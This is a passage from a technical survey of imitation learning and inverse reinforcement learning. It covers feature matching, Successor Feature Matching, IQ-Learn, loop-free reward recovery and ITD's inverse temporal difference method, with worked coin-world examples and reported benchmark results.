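Suppose an optimal demonstrator tosses a coin between two actions in every state. The clone disagrees with it half the time but loses nothing, because both actions must be optimal. With H = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the general bound allows a loss of 2, and the second bound allows a loss of 0.4 plus the gap. Halving the general bound requires cutting the error rate to a quarter, but if the demonstrator is optimal, halving the error rate is enough to halve the second bound. Cloning does not require a near-optimal demonstrator, but it may need far fewer recordings when it has one.

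### Matching feature totals

A learner can also imitate a demonstrator without copying individual actions. Let μ(π) be the feature totals, or feature expectations, of a policy π. If the reward is φ·w, then

return of π = E[Σ γᵗ φ(s_t,a_t) · w] = μ(π) · w,

so if μ(π) = μ(π_E), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy, then μ(π)·w = μ(π_E)·w for every w.

A learner that matches the demonstrator's feature totals gets the same return as the demonstrator under every reward that is linear in the features, so it does not need to know which of these rewards the demonstrator was trying to maximize. If the two vectors of totals are a distance ε apart, the returns differ by at most ε times the length of the reward's weight vector w.

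Feature totals cover the whole episode, so they include the consequences of every mistake the learner makes. But to measure its own totals, the learner needs either practice in the environment or a model of it, while cloning needs only the recordings.

The guarantee also depends on the features. If the discount factor is close to 1, a driver who brakes hard ten times in a row has nearly the same feature total as one who brakes hard ten times over a long journey. Matching this total is not enough if the goal is to avoid runs of hard braking.

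The proof holds even if the demonstrator performs badly. For example, a demonstrator whose goal is to collect red coins might always walk from S to M and pick up the green coin. Its totals would be (0,0.9), the same as B's. A learner that matches them gets zero reward under this demonstrator's goal and the maximum under B's. In both cases the learner does as well as its demonstrator, so it is near-optimal for the goal we care about only if the demonstrator was.

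### Successor Feature Matching

Many methods for matching feature totals set up a game in which one player looks for the reward under which the learner falls furthest short of the demonstrator, and the other trains the learner on that reward. This game can be unstable, and each round involves a compute-heavy reinforcement learning problem. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) observe in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* that a formula can replace the first player when rewards are linear in the features.

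Let ψ̂_E be the demonstrator's feature totals from the start of an episode and ψ̂ the learner's. Under weights w, the learner falls short by (ψ̂_E − ψ̂)·w. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one that makes this product largest points in the same direction as ψ̂_E − ψ̂. The worst-case reward is therefore just the difference between the totals, and Successor Feature Matching (SFM) recomputes it as the learner improves. Each round of training has six steps:

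1. Run the current policy and add its experience to a stored collection of transitions.
2. Compute the demonstrator's totals by adding up the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging over trajectories. Because the features change during training, SFM keeps a moving average.
3. Update a network that predicts the learner's successor features ψ(s,a), by moving each prediction towards φ(s) + γψ(s′,a′), where a′ is the current policy's action in s′.
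4. Estimate the learner's totals ψ̂ from these predictions and set w = ψ̂_E − ψ̂.
5. Adjust the policy to make actions with a high ψ(s,a)·w more likely.
6. Update the network that computes the features.

Step 4 could use predictions for starting states only, but Jain and colleagues use every stored transition. Let f(s) be the learner's predicted totals from state s. Along any trajectory, the discounted sum of f(s_t) − γf(s_{t+1}) equals f(s₀), because each later term is added once and subtracted once. Averaging this difference over stored transitions and dividing by 1 − γ therefore gives the predicted totals from the start, even if older policies collected the transitions. The identity is exact when the learner samples transitions according to their discounted frequency.

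Step 5 is an ordinary policy gradient, which changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return fastest. For a policy with parameters θ, that direction is

w · E[∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ψ(s,a)].

Here ψ·w gives the value Q of each action, so the same successor features serve both to find the worst-case reward and to improve the policy under it. Standard reinforcement learning would estimate Q with a separate network.

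Suppose an SFM learner in the coin world is imitating A from S. It currently takes L half the time, and always goes on from M when it gets there. Its totals are (0.5, 0.45) and A's are (1, 0), so w = (0.5, −0.45). Under these weights L is worth 0.5 and R is worth 0.9 × (−0.45), or about −0.41, so the learner makes L more likely. As the learner approaches A's behaviour, w shrinks towards zero and the updates stop.

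A is indifferent to green coins, but throughout this process w points in the direction (1,−0.9), as if A disliked them. This is because w measures how the learner currently differs from A, not A's preferences. SFM recovers a policy, whereas ITD also estimates what each demonstrator wants.

SFM can also learn from recordings without actions, such as video or motion capture, if the features depend only on states, because the demonstrator's totals can then be computed from the states alone. Cloning cannot use such data because there are no actions to copy. The only actions SFM needs in steps 3 and 5 are the learner's own, which are available.

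Jain and colleagues do not assume the features are given. They compared six ways of getting them, using a fixed random network and five networks trained for different tasks: compressing and reconstructing states, predicting the next state from the features and an action, predicting the action between two states, making distances between features reflect travel time, and adversarially telling the learner from the demonstrator. Predicting the next state worked best overall, with the highest average return on five of ten tasks. The choice matters a great deal for some robot bodies. On a task where a four-legged robot jumps, features trained to predict the next state gave a return of 799, compared with 151 for those trained to predict the action. The guarantee still covers only rewards that are linear in whatever features the network learns. Jain and colleagues expect features that distinguish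 many behaviours to be rich enough, but they support this with experiments rather than a proof.

The SFM experiments used ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies run, walk, stand and jump. The demonstrator was an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning for a million steps, and each learner got one recorded demonstration. Two of the comparison methods used the recorded actions: cloning and IQ-Learn, which estimates the demonstrator's Q directly. The other three, OPOLO, MM and GAIfO, were adversarial and used only states, as SFM does. The table gives average returns over ten runs for four of the tasks.

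| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Best adversarial method | SFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 77 | 1 | 782 | 649 |
| Quadruped run | 52 | 175 | 434 | 672 |
| Walker run | 25 | 22 | 706 | 654 |
| Walker walk | 35 | 25 | 793 | 917 |

Jain and colleagues report that SFM's mean normalised return over all ten tasks was 16% higher than that of its competitors. SFM had the highest average return on six tasks, and an adversarial method beat it on the other four. SFM also depended less on the quality of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm. With a weaker one, its return on quadruped run was 706, while MM's fell from 434 to 107 and GAIfO's from 289 to 94.

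Cloning did poorly, as we would expect from the compounding argument when there is only one demonstration, and Jain and colleagues also blame its behaviour in states that the demonstration doesn't cover. But SFM had a large advantage in the comparison, because it practised in the simulator for a million steps and cloning didn't practise at all. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that SFM doesn't solve the problem of exploration, so even with practice a learner may take a long time to find the states that the demonstrator visited.

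The experiments used one competent demonstrator per task. With several demonstrators, a learner can run SFM separately for each, which takes more practice. If it pools their recordings instead, the second step averages their feature totals, and the learner is trained to match that average.

### Matching a group of teachers

Averaging is reasonable when the demonstrators want almost the same thing. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study demonstrators whose preference vectors are noisy copies of a common one:

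w_i = w₀ + η_i,

where w₀ is the common goal and η_i is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher i. Each teacher acts optimally for its own w_i, and the learner sees one trajectory from each. It wants to do well under w₀, which no teacher may exactly have.

The benchmark is the uniform mixture, a policy that picks one teacher at random at the start of each episode and follows that teacher throughout. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, with enough teachers and long enough trajectories, any policy whose feature totals are within ε/3 of the average recorded totals has, with high probability, a return under w₀ no more than ε below the mixture's. This holds because returns are linear in the feature totals. The remaining 2ε/3 allows for errors in the recorded totals, which arise because the number of teachers is limited and each recording stops after a limited number of steps. Abbeel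 and Ng's algorithm and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning both match feature totals, so a learner can run either directly on the pooled recordings.

How good the mixture is depends on the noise. Let μ₀ be the totals of the best policy under w₀ and μ_i those of teacher i. The teacher's shortfall under the common goal is

w₀·(μ₀ − μ_i) = w_i·(μ₀ − μ_i) − η_i·(μ₀ − μ_i).

The first term on the right is at most zero because teacher i's policy is the best one under w_i. The shortfall is therefore at most the length of η_i times the distance between the two sets of totals. This bound depends on how close the teacher is to optimal, although the matching itself does not. If the teacher falls short of its own best return, the first term can be as large as that gap, which raises the bound by the same amount. Noothigattu and colleagues bound the mixture's expected shortfall under mild conditions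 on the noise, and show that in the worst case the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of features.

Adding more teachers does not remove this shortfall, because the mixture always includes teachers whose noise led them to worse policies. A cleverer algorithm cannot always do better either. Noothigattu and colleagues construct an environment with one state, three actions and two features. The first action is best under the common goal because it has a moderate amount of both features, but noise leads some teachers to overvalue one feature and choose an action that specialises in it. They adjust the actions so that exactly a third of teachers choose each one. They then add two more features and find a second common goal under which a different action is best but the teachers still divide into thirds. Even infinitely many teachers would produce the same data under both goals, so no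 algorithm can tell which action to prefer. Methods that aim to beat the demonstrator need further information or assumptions to resolve this ambiguity.

A and B fit the like-minded assumption poorly, since their preference vectors have nothing in common, but they show what pooling does. In episodes from S, their feature totals are (1,0) and (0,0.9), which average to (0.5,0.45). Under their averaged goal of (0.5,0.5), a policy that matches the pooled totals earns 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.475. This is 95% of the 0.5 earned by the best policy, which always takes L. But the matching policy earns only half of the best possible total under each demonstrator's own goal: 0.5 out of 1 for A and 0.45 out of 0.9 for B.

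Which of these figures matters depends on why the demonstrators differ. Noothigattu and colleagues have in mind a system that should follow a society's values, and they compare moral judgement to grammar, where people share rules but apply them imperfectly. If A's and B's tastes are errors of this kind, the method is meant to average them out. If A is a passenger who really wants red coins, the learner should match A's totals alone.

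## Recovering a value function by inverting the choice rule

A cloned policy gives the probability of each action, but not how much better one action is than another. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the learner can calculate this from the probabilities. Suppose demonstrator C takes L on 73% of its visits to S and R on the other 27%. With β = 1, the soft-optimal formula gives

Q(S,L) − Q(S,R) = log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0.

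The recordings contain only the actions that C chose, so the learner must estimate the frequencies. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast this with knowledge distillation, where one neural network learns from another's full set of action probabilities. If the 73% comes from 100 visits to S, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in value is about 0.55 to 1.44. If C never took R in those visits, the estimated difference is infinite. Practical methods therefore fit a model that shares information between similar states.

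### From action values to a reward

An action's value is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Rearranging gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · E[V(s′)].

The frequencies determine Q only up to a constant in each state. This freedom is the potential shaping described in the first section. Adding 5 to both Q(S,L) and Q(S,R) leaves C's policy unchanged but raises V(S) by 5. The implied rewards for L and R therefore rise by 5, and the implied reward for "back", which leads to S, falls by 4.5.

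The right V depends on which Q the learner puts into the soft-optimal formula. If Q is that of the optimal policy, V(s) is the highest Q(s,a). If Q is that of C's own policy, V(s) is the average of Q(s,a) under that policy. In the maximum-entropy model, it is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)).

This choice is convenient because the softmax formula then becomes log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) for every action.

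Suppose C also takes "back" on 73% of its visits to M, and the learner knows that R and "back" pay nothing. In the maximum-entropy model, Q(S,R) = 0.9 × V(M) and Q(M,back) = 0.9 × V(S), so

V(S) = 0.9 × V(M) − log 0.27 and V(M) = 0.9 × V(S) − log 0.73.

The solution is V(S) = 8.38 and V(M) = 7.86. A red coin is then worth 8.38 + log 0.73 = 8.07, and a green one 7.86 + log 0.27 = 6.55. With the same frequencies, the other two definitions of V give different results.

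| Definition of V(s) | Red coin | Green coin | Green ÷ red |
|---|---|---|---|
| log Σ exp(Q(s,a)) | 8.07 | 6.55 | 0.81 |
| Highest Q(s,a) | 5.23 | 3.72 | 0.71 |
| Average Q(s,a) under C's policy | 2.82 | 1.30 | 0.46 |

Coins are worth the most in the maximum-entropy model because picking one up ends the episode, and with it the bonus for acting randomly. The definition matters because C makes so many mistakes. If C took L and "back" 99% of the time, a green coin would be worth 0.70 or 0.71 times as much as a red one under all three definitions.

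### Classification followed by regression

Klein, Piot and colleagues (2013), in *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning*, carry out the inversion with two ordinary supervised learning problems. The first is to train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. Many classifiers do this by giving every action a score q(s,a) and predicting the action with the highest score. The method treats these scores as action values. For each recorded transition from s to s′, it computes

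r̂ = q(s,a) − γ · max q(s′,a′),

where the maximum is over all actions a′. The second problem is to fit a regression to these numbers, which averages out the randomness in s′ and extends the reward to new states. The learner never has to solve a Markov decision process, whereas many earlier methods solved a new one for every candidate reward.

The competence assumption enters in the line

π_E(s) = the action with the highest q(s,a),

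where π_E is the expert's policy. This makes the expert exactly optimal rather than soft-optimal, which is why the formula for r̂ uses the maximum. A classifier may also choose any scores that rank the expert's action first, so the differences between scores need not measure anything about the expert. If the classifier is a logistic regression, the scores are log-probabilities up to a constant in each state. The corresponding line is then π_E(a|s) = exp(q(s,a)) / Σ exp(q(s,a′)), and log Σ exp should replace the maximum.

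Klein and colleagues prove that the expert is near-optimal for the reward they compute. If the regression is exact, the scores satisfy the recursion for the optimal Q under that reward, so always taking the highest-scoring action is optimal. An expert who takes another action loses the difference between its score and the highest score. If this happens on a fraction p of the expert's discounted steps, and each loss is at most Δ, the expert's total loss is at most pΔ/(1 − γ). With p = 0.01, Δ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the expert is within 0.2 of optimal.

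This guarantee applies to the computed reward, which may differ from the expert's own. If a demonstrator always takes the same wrong turn, a classifier can easily predict that choice, so the method will find a reward under which the wrong turn is best. The method therefore relies on the demonstrator being good at the task. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, describes the intended teacher as someone who has this skill but no computing expertise.

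The method needs transitions that include the next state. If all the transitions come from the expert, the regression has no examples of the actions the expert avoided, so Klein and colleagues use heuristics to compensate. They tested the version with heuristics on a highway driving simulator and on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car has to get out of a valley. They report that it compared well with the best existing methods, but both problems are small.

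*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (2025) applies the same idea to soft-optimal experts. A classifier estimates the expert's action probabilities, and repeated regressions then solve a linear equation that contains them. Such an equation can be linear because, once the learner knows the probabilities, their logarithms are constants, as in the two equations for V(S) and V(M) above. The paper gives error bounds for finite data and reports results at least as good as those of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

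### IQ-Learn: one network for the policy and the reward

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) trains a single network for Q and computes both the policy and the reward from it. It starts from the previous section's game, in which one player picks the reward and the other trains the learner, and increases the learner's return with a bonus for acting randomly.

Two facts simplify this game. For any fixed policy, the formula r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)] pairs each reward with exactly one Q, so the first player can search over Q instead. And for any Q, the second player's best reply is the softmax of Q, which takes no training to find. What remains is to maximise one function:

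J(Q) = E_expert[φ(r(s,a))] − (1 − γ) · E[V(s₀)],

where r(s,a) is the reward implied by Q, V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a)), s₀ is a starting state, and E_expert averages over the expert's discounted steps. The first term favours a Q that implies high rewards for what the expert did. The second penalises a Q that promises high values to any soft-optimal agent. The function φ keeps the rewards from growing without limit, and one choice that worked well is φ(x) = x − x²/4α, with α a positive constant.

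When the learner has only recordings, Garg and colleagues replace the second term with the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the expert's steps. The two are equal because the later terms cancel, as they do in SFM. With the quadratic φ, the objective becomes

J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] − E_expert[r(s,a)²] / 4α.

Q(s,a) − V(s) is the log-probability of an action under the softmax policy, so the first term is the one that behavioural cloning maximises. Without practice, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with a penalty on large implied rewards.

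Replacing the second player with a softmax made only the learner soft-optimal. The expert becomes soft-optimal when the method fits Q to the recordings, because the fit can be perfect only if

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)).

The penalty also sets the constants that the frequencies don't determine, but its choice may not reflect the expert's preferences. Suppose that C's episodes start equally often at S and M, and that the learner no longer knows that R and "back" have zero reward. A weak penalty then selects rewards of about 0.27 for L, −1.23 for R, −0.74 for "on" and −0.27 for "back". These rewards produce exactly the same soft-optimal policy as coins worth 8.07 and 6.55, but they make the green coin look like something to avoid.

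Garg and colleagues tested a version that also interacts with the environment, taking half its training samples from the expert and half from its own experience. The five tasks each involved controlling a different simulated body in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with one demonstration per task. The table gives returns, including those of the best of three earlier imitation methods on each task.

| Task | Best earlier method | IQ-Learn | Expert |
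|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3312 | 3546 | 3533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4081 | 5077 | 5098 |
| Walker | 4108 | 5134 | 5275 |
| Ant | 2299 | 4363 | 4700 |
| Humanoid | 645 | 5227 | 5313 |

These are excellent imitation results, but IQ-Learn did far worse than SFM on the DeepMind Control tasks in the previous section's table.

The evidence on the recovered rewards is also mixed. Garg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the learned and true rewards on Hopper. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between 0.34 and 0.65 for IQ-Learn on six maze and manipulation tasks.

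Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards depend on the environment's transitions, which prevents simple transfer to a new environment. They also warn that errors in the expert's data can propagate.

### Loop-free recovery for continuous actions

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a demonstrator hardly ever repeats one exactly, so the learner estimates how the probability density changes with the angle instead of comparing frequencies. Suppose a driver's steering angles at a certain bend follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The log-density at angle a is −(a − 10)²/8 plus a constant. If the driver is soft-optimal with β = 1, steering at 12 degrees is worth 0.5 less than steering at 10, and steering at 14 is worth 2 less.

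Chen and colleagues use this idea to recover a reward in three stages. They train each network once and then freeze it, which avoids the usual loop of alternately improving the reward and the policy.

The starting point is a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by removing noise. During training, the network receives recorded actions with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. Removing the noise moves an action towards those the demonstrator would take. Reversing the sign of the predicted noise and suitably rescaling it therefore gives an estimate of the gradient of log π_E(a|s), which points in the direction in which the action's log-probability rises fastest.

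In Chen and colleagues' version of soft-optimality, the expert starts from a reference policy μ and departs from it in favour of valuable actions:

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) · exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ),

where λ plays the role of 1/β. Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the action. V(s) disappears because it doesn't depend on the action. Setting π_E = π* then gives

∇_a Q(s,a) = λ · (∇_a log π_E(a|s) − ∇_a log μ(a|s)).

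The assumption π_E = π* lets us infer from the diffusion policy which actions the demonstrator values. Without it, the policy would show only which actions the demonstrator commonly takes.

The first stage trains a Q-network to have these gradients. It also pushes the value of each recorded action a fixed margin above the values of slightly altered actions, which can conflict with soft-optimality. If the driver above once steered at 12 degrees, the gradient implies that 11.9 would have been slightly better, but the margin pushes the value of 12 higher. Chen and colleagues note that a large margin may conflict with the gradients, and they found that success depended heavily on its size. On the smallest of three mazes, a margin of 1 gave a success rate of 98%, but margins of 0.5 and 2 gave 57% and 61%.

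To get V from Q, the learner needs λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(Q(s,a)/λ) over actions drawn from μ. This average covers infinitely many actions, so Chen and colleagues train another network to estimate V(s) by minimising the average of

exp(z) − z − 1, where z = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ.

The minimum is where the average of exp(z) equals 1, and solving that condition for V(s) gives the required logarithm.

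The gradients show only how Q changes with the action within a state, so the recovered Q may be wrong by an offset b(s) that differs from state to state. In the second stage, Chen and colleagues train a network to choose offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero once an episode has ended, and then fit V again. As in IQ-Learn, the preference for small rewards is a way to choose one answer, not evidence about the expert. Leaving out the offsets worsened results on every task where they tried it.

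The third stage computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for each transition and trains a reward network to predict it.

All three stages work from stored data, which must include transitions from the reference policy as well as the expert's demonstrations. Chen and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations for each maze, 200 each for a block-pushing task and a robot hand holding a pen, and 19 for a robot in a kitchen. Performance fell when they halved or quartered these numbers.

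Across the six tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight other methods and 0.53 for IQ-Learn. The method was also faster. On the kitchen task it took 1.87 hours, including training the diffusion policy, while the fastest alternative took 3.33 hours and IQ-Learn took 13.72.

A high correlation did not always make the reward useful for training. On the largest maze the correlation was 0.84, but with the default settings, a policy trained on the recovered reward reached the goal only 31% of the time. Correlation measures agreement on individual steps, and a policy can still exploit the places where the recovered reward is wrong.

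Gradients also carry less information than frequencies when the demonstrator's actions form separate groups. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle on the left 73% of the time and on the right 27%, but never drives straight at it. In the coin world, we could infer from such frequencies that one option was worth 1.0 more than the other. Gradients measured close to the recorded actions describe the left and right routes separately, so they don't reveal how much more one route is worth than the other. Chen and colleagues' proof that only the offset b(s) is missing therefore covers a single connected region of actions.

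The reference policy μ matters too, because behavior that μ already explains does not count as a preference. On a simulated hopping robot, the return was 3414 with a uniform reference policy and 3868 with a Gaussian one, but the uniform policy did better on two other robots. Chen and colleagues point out that demonstrations cannot separate an unknown reference policy from the reward without further assumptions.

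### Several demonstrators, one expert at a time

The cascaded method, IQ-Learn and loop-free recovery all model a single expert, so a learner with several demonstrators has to run its chosen method once for each. At the kitchen task's running times, twenty demonstrators would take about 37 hours with loop-free recovery and 274 hours with IQ-Learn. Each run also uses only one demonstrator's recordings, even though all the demonstrators act in the same environment.

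Rewards from separate runs are also hard to compare, because the constants can differ from run to run. For example, IQ-Learn's penalty gives more weight to states that a demonstrator visits often. It can therefore learn different rewards for two demonstrators with the same reward and policy, just because their episodes start in different places.

A learner with its own goal can make little use of a separate Q for each demonstrator. A's Q gives the value of A's behaviour to A, but not to an agent who wants green coins, because it already includes A's preferences. Filos and colleagues note that, with one demonstrator, ITD amounts to finding a Q whose softmax gives the observed policy and then finding a reward that accounts for that Q. With several demonstrators, ITD separates each one's preferences from the rest of Q.

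## Recovering successor features from several demonstrators at once

A learner that knows the features can estimate a demonstrator's successor features by adding up the discounted features along each recording, as SFM does. This estimate doesn't require the demonstrator to be competent. Competence matters only when the learner infers which preference vector led to the demonstrator's behaviour.

ITD is for learners that don't know the features. It has to infer from behaviour what the demonstrators care about, so its features and successor features depend on the competence assumption as much as its preference vectors do.

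### Learning from a single expert

An earlier method learns its features before it learns anything about the reward. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, train a network to predict both the expert's action and the next state, and use its hidden layers as φ. The same network supplies an initial policy. The method then repeats three steps:

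1. Estimate the current policy's successor features much as SFM does, but using only transitions from the expert's recordings.
2. Look for the shortest weight vector w under which the expert's feature totals beat those of every earlier policy by a fixed margin.
3. Train a new policy on the reward φ·w.

The recordings cover only the states the expert visited, so step 1 gives unreliable estimates for policies that visit other states. Lee and colleagues therefore start from a policy close to the expert's. Step 2 assumes that the expert is better than every policy the learner has tried.

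They tested the method on three small control problems, using between 1 and 1,000 episodes from a trained agent. It did better than two earlier methods that also learn only from recordings, and it matched or beat its own initial network, which imitates the agent directly. They also applied it to clinicians' decisions about treating sepsis in intensive care.

This method would also need a separate run for each demonstrator. The preference vectors would not be comparable across runs, because the third feature in one run might be unrelated to the third feature in another.

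### The two losses in ITD

ITD gives each demonstrator k its own successor features ψ_k and preference vector w_k, but uses the same features φ for everyone. It models each demonstrator as soft-optimal for its own goal:

π_k(a|s) = exp(ψ_k(s,a)·w_k) / Σ exp(ψ_k(s,a′)·w_k),

with the sum over all actions a′. The learner fits this model to demonstrator k's recordings with the log loss from behavioural cloning, which adjusts ψ_k and w_k until actions that the demonstrator often took have high values.

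On its own, the cloning loss would make ψ_k·w_k an ordinary classifier, and nothing would make ψ_k a total of anything. The inverse temporal difference loss supplies that meaning:

L_ITD = average of ‖ψ_k(s,a) − φ(s,a) − γψ̄_k(s′,a′)‖.

Here s′ is the next recorded state, a′ is the action the demonstrator took there, and ψ̄_k is a slightly older copy of the network for ψ_k. Ordinary temporal difference learning fits ψ to a known φ, whereas ITD starts with a ψ that explains behaviour and fits a φ consistent with that ψ. The cascaded method of Klein and colleagues does the same with single numbers instead of vectors.

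L_ITD must also be combined with the cloning loss, because setting φ and every ψ_k to zero would make L_ITD zero. This solution implies that every demonstrator acts uniformly at random, so the cloning loss rules it out unless they do act that way.

When the learner computes the gradient of L_ITD, it treats ψ̄_k(s′,a′) as a constant, which is called a stop-gradient. One reason is that soft-optimal demonstrators vary their actions. A demonstrator at S sometimes takes L and sometimes R, so the loss is positive even when all the estimates are right. Without the stop-gradient, the learner could reduce the loss by making ψ(S,L) and ψ(S,R) more alike, and so lose information about what the demonstrator prefers. Using an older copy of ψ for the target also keeps the target from shifting at every update. Filos and colleagues refreshed the copy every 100 to 2,500 updates, depending on the environment.

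Each round of training alternates between the losses:

1. Draw a batch of recorded trajectories, each with its demonstrator's identity.
2. Compute the cloning loss and adjust ψ_k and w_k to reduce it.
3. Compute the inverse temporal difference loss on the same trajectories and adjust φ and ψ_k to reduce it.

The features φ do not appear in the cloning loss, so the demonstrators' behaviour affects them only through ψ_k, which both losses adjust. After training, the estimated reward of demonstrator k is φ(s,a)·w_k. The learner needs no simulator and does not have to train a policy along the way.

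Step 2 also includes an L1 penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the absolute values in w_k, which favours preference vectors with few non-zero entries. Suppose the learner in the coin world replaced the red and green features with two mixtures of the same length, giving L the features (0.71,0.71) and "on" the features (0.71,−0.71). A's preference vector would become (0.71,0.71) and B's (0.71,−0.71). The rewards would stay the same, but the penalty on each vector would rise by 41%, so the penalty favours using one feature per coin. The review *Predictive representations* (2024) lists this sparsity among the ways to make features describe independent things. The penalty only has this effect if the scale of the features stays fixed, because doubling φ and halving every w_k leaves the rewards unchanged and halves the penalty.

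All the networks share an encoder that turns the state into a vector. This vector feeds one network for φ and two for each demonstrator's ψ_k, where the second is there to guard against overestimated values. Each w_k is just a list of numbers. Filos and colleagues used 8 features for driving, 4 for a grid of coloured coins and 64 for a video game.

The recursion contains no bonus for acting randomly, so ITD models a demonstrator's policy as a softmax of that policy's own value, which accounts for its mistakes, rather than as the maximum-entropy optimum. This is why C's green coin was worth 0.46 of a red one under ITD in the previous section, but 0.81 under the maximum-entropy model.

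### Inverting the coin world

Suppose the learner has already found the successor features of A and B in the first section's table. It can then recover an action's features by taking that action's successor features and subtracting 0.9 times those of the demonstrator's next choice. L and "on" end the episode, so they have nothing to subtract.

| State and action | From A's successor features | From B's successor features | Recovered φ |
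|---|---|---|---|
| S, L | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| S, R | (0.81, 0) − 0.9 × (0.9, 0) | (0, 0.9) − 0.9 × (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| M, on | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| M, back | (0.9, 0) − 0.9 × (1, 0) | (0, 0.81) − 0.9 × (0, 0.9) | (0, 0) |

After R, A and B take different actions and then collect different coins, but R has the features (0,0) in both rows. One feature map therefore fits both demonstrators, which differ only in ψ_k and w_k.

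The table uses all four actions for both demonstrators, but L_ITD uses only actions that a demonstrator took. Demonstrator A always takes L at S and "back" at M, so its recordings determine the features of those two actions. B's recordings determine the features of R and "on", so the two sets of recordings together determine the whole feature map, which neither would alone.

The same restriction can make some successor features inaccurate. Since A never takes R, only the cloning loss affects the estimate of A's ψ(S,R), and it only requires R to look much worse than L. The estimate could be far from the true (0.81,0). The recordings contain enough information to estimate it correctly, because B's episodes show that R leads to M and picks up nothing, and A's show what A does at M. But L_ITD never combines one demonstrator's transitions with another's choices. ITD's successor features are therefore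 most reliable for actions the demonstrator took often, which matters when a learner reuses them for a new goal.

### What the theorem guarantees

Filos and colleagues prove that if ITD minimises both losses exactly, the reward it finds for each demonstrator is the true one up to scale and potential shaping. The proof has three steps. The cloning loss is lowest when the model reproduces the demonstrator's action frequencies. These determine action values only up to a constant in each state, so all the learner can conclude is that

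ψ_k(s,a)·w_k = βQ_k(s,a) + F_k(s),

where Q_k is the demonstrator's true action value and F_k is an arbitrary function of the state. If L_ITD is zero, the features must satisfy

φ(s,a) = ψ_k(s,a) − γψ_k(s′,a′).

Taking the dot product with w_k and substituting the equation for ψ_k·w_k gives

φ(s,a)·w_k = βr_k(s,a) + F_k(s) − γF_k(s′),

since Q_k(s,a) − γQ_k(s′,a′) is the demonstrator's reward r_k(s,a). The last two terms are potential shaping, with −F_k as the potential.

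In the coin world, we can shape the features themselves by giving M a potential of (2,0) and S a potential of (0,0). L keeps the features (1,0), R gets (1.8,0), "on" gets (−2,1) and "back" gets (−2,0). With the original preference vectors, these features explain A and B just as well as the true ones. For B, for example, the successor features of R are still (1.8,0) + 0.9 × (−2,1) = (0,0.9). But the first feature, which should detect red coins, is now highest for walking towards M, where there is no red coin.

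Adding demonstrators does not remove this ambiguity. Shaping the features subtracts the same vector from every action's successor features in a state, so it does not change any demonstrator's choices, whatever its preferences. This agrees with the results of Cao and colleagues and of Rolland and colleagues, who need experts with different discounts or environments to reduce the ambiguity.

Sharing features ties the demonstrators' rewards together only if there are fewer features than demonstrators. Suppose a third demonstrator wants both coins equally, with weights (1,1). If ITD may use only two features, this demonstrator's reward must be a combination of A's and B's, so its potential must be the sum of theirs. With three features, the learner could give each demonstrator a private feature equal to that demonstrator's own shaped reward, and each potential could be anything. Filos and colleagues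 used 64 features for three demonstrators in the video game FruitBot. Any benefit from sharing there came from how the networks learn and generalise, because the theorem guarantees no more than it would for three separate runs.

The proof is also slightly imprecise about which value function it needs. It describes Q_k as the optimal value function for the demonstrator's task, but the last step requires the value of the policy that the demonstrator actually follows. For a red-coin collector with β = 1 who chooses according to the optimal values, ITD would assign a reward of about 0.23 to R and 0.08 to "back", on a scale where a red coin is worth 1, although neither action picks up anything. These rewards appear because the optimal values assume perfect play from the next state onwards, while the recorded next actions include mistakes; they are not the result of shaping. With β = 10 the spurious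 rewards are at most about 0.02, so the discrepancy is serious only for poor demonstrators.

A related difficulty is that L_ITD generally cannot reach zero when a demonstrator varies its next action. The equation for φ can then hold only on average. Minimising the squared error would find the right average, but the paper's loss is not squared, and minimising it as printed gives a kind of median instead.

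In practice, training only comes close to the minimum, which may not be enough. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two experts in different environments. Both are approximately optimal under the exact opposite of their true reward, and a policy trained on that opposite reward performs poorly in a new environment. The coin world has a similar problem when the demonstrators are careless. In ITD's model, an agent with weights (0.1,0) takes L on about 52% of its visits to S, compared with about 48% for an agent with weights (−0.1,0). A small error in the frequencies could make a liking for red coins look like an aversion, so preferences are much easier to recover from demonstrators who pursue them consistently.

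### How well the inferred rewards worked

Filos and colleagues tested the inferred rewards in 2021 by training a new agent on them and measuring its return under the true reward. They divided this by the return of the same kind of agent trained on the true reward, so a perfect score is 1. There were three environments:

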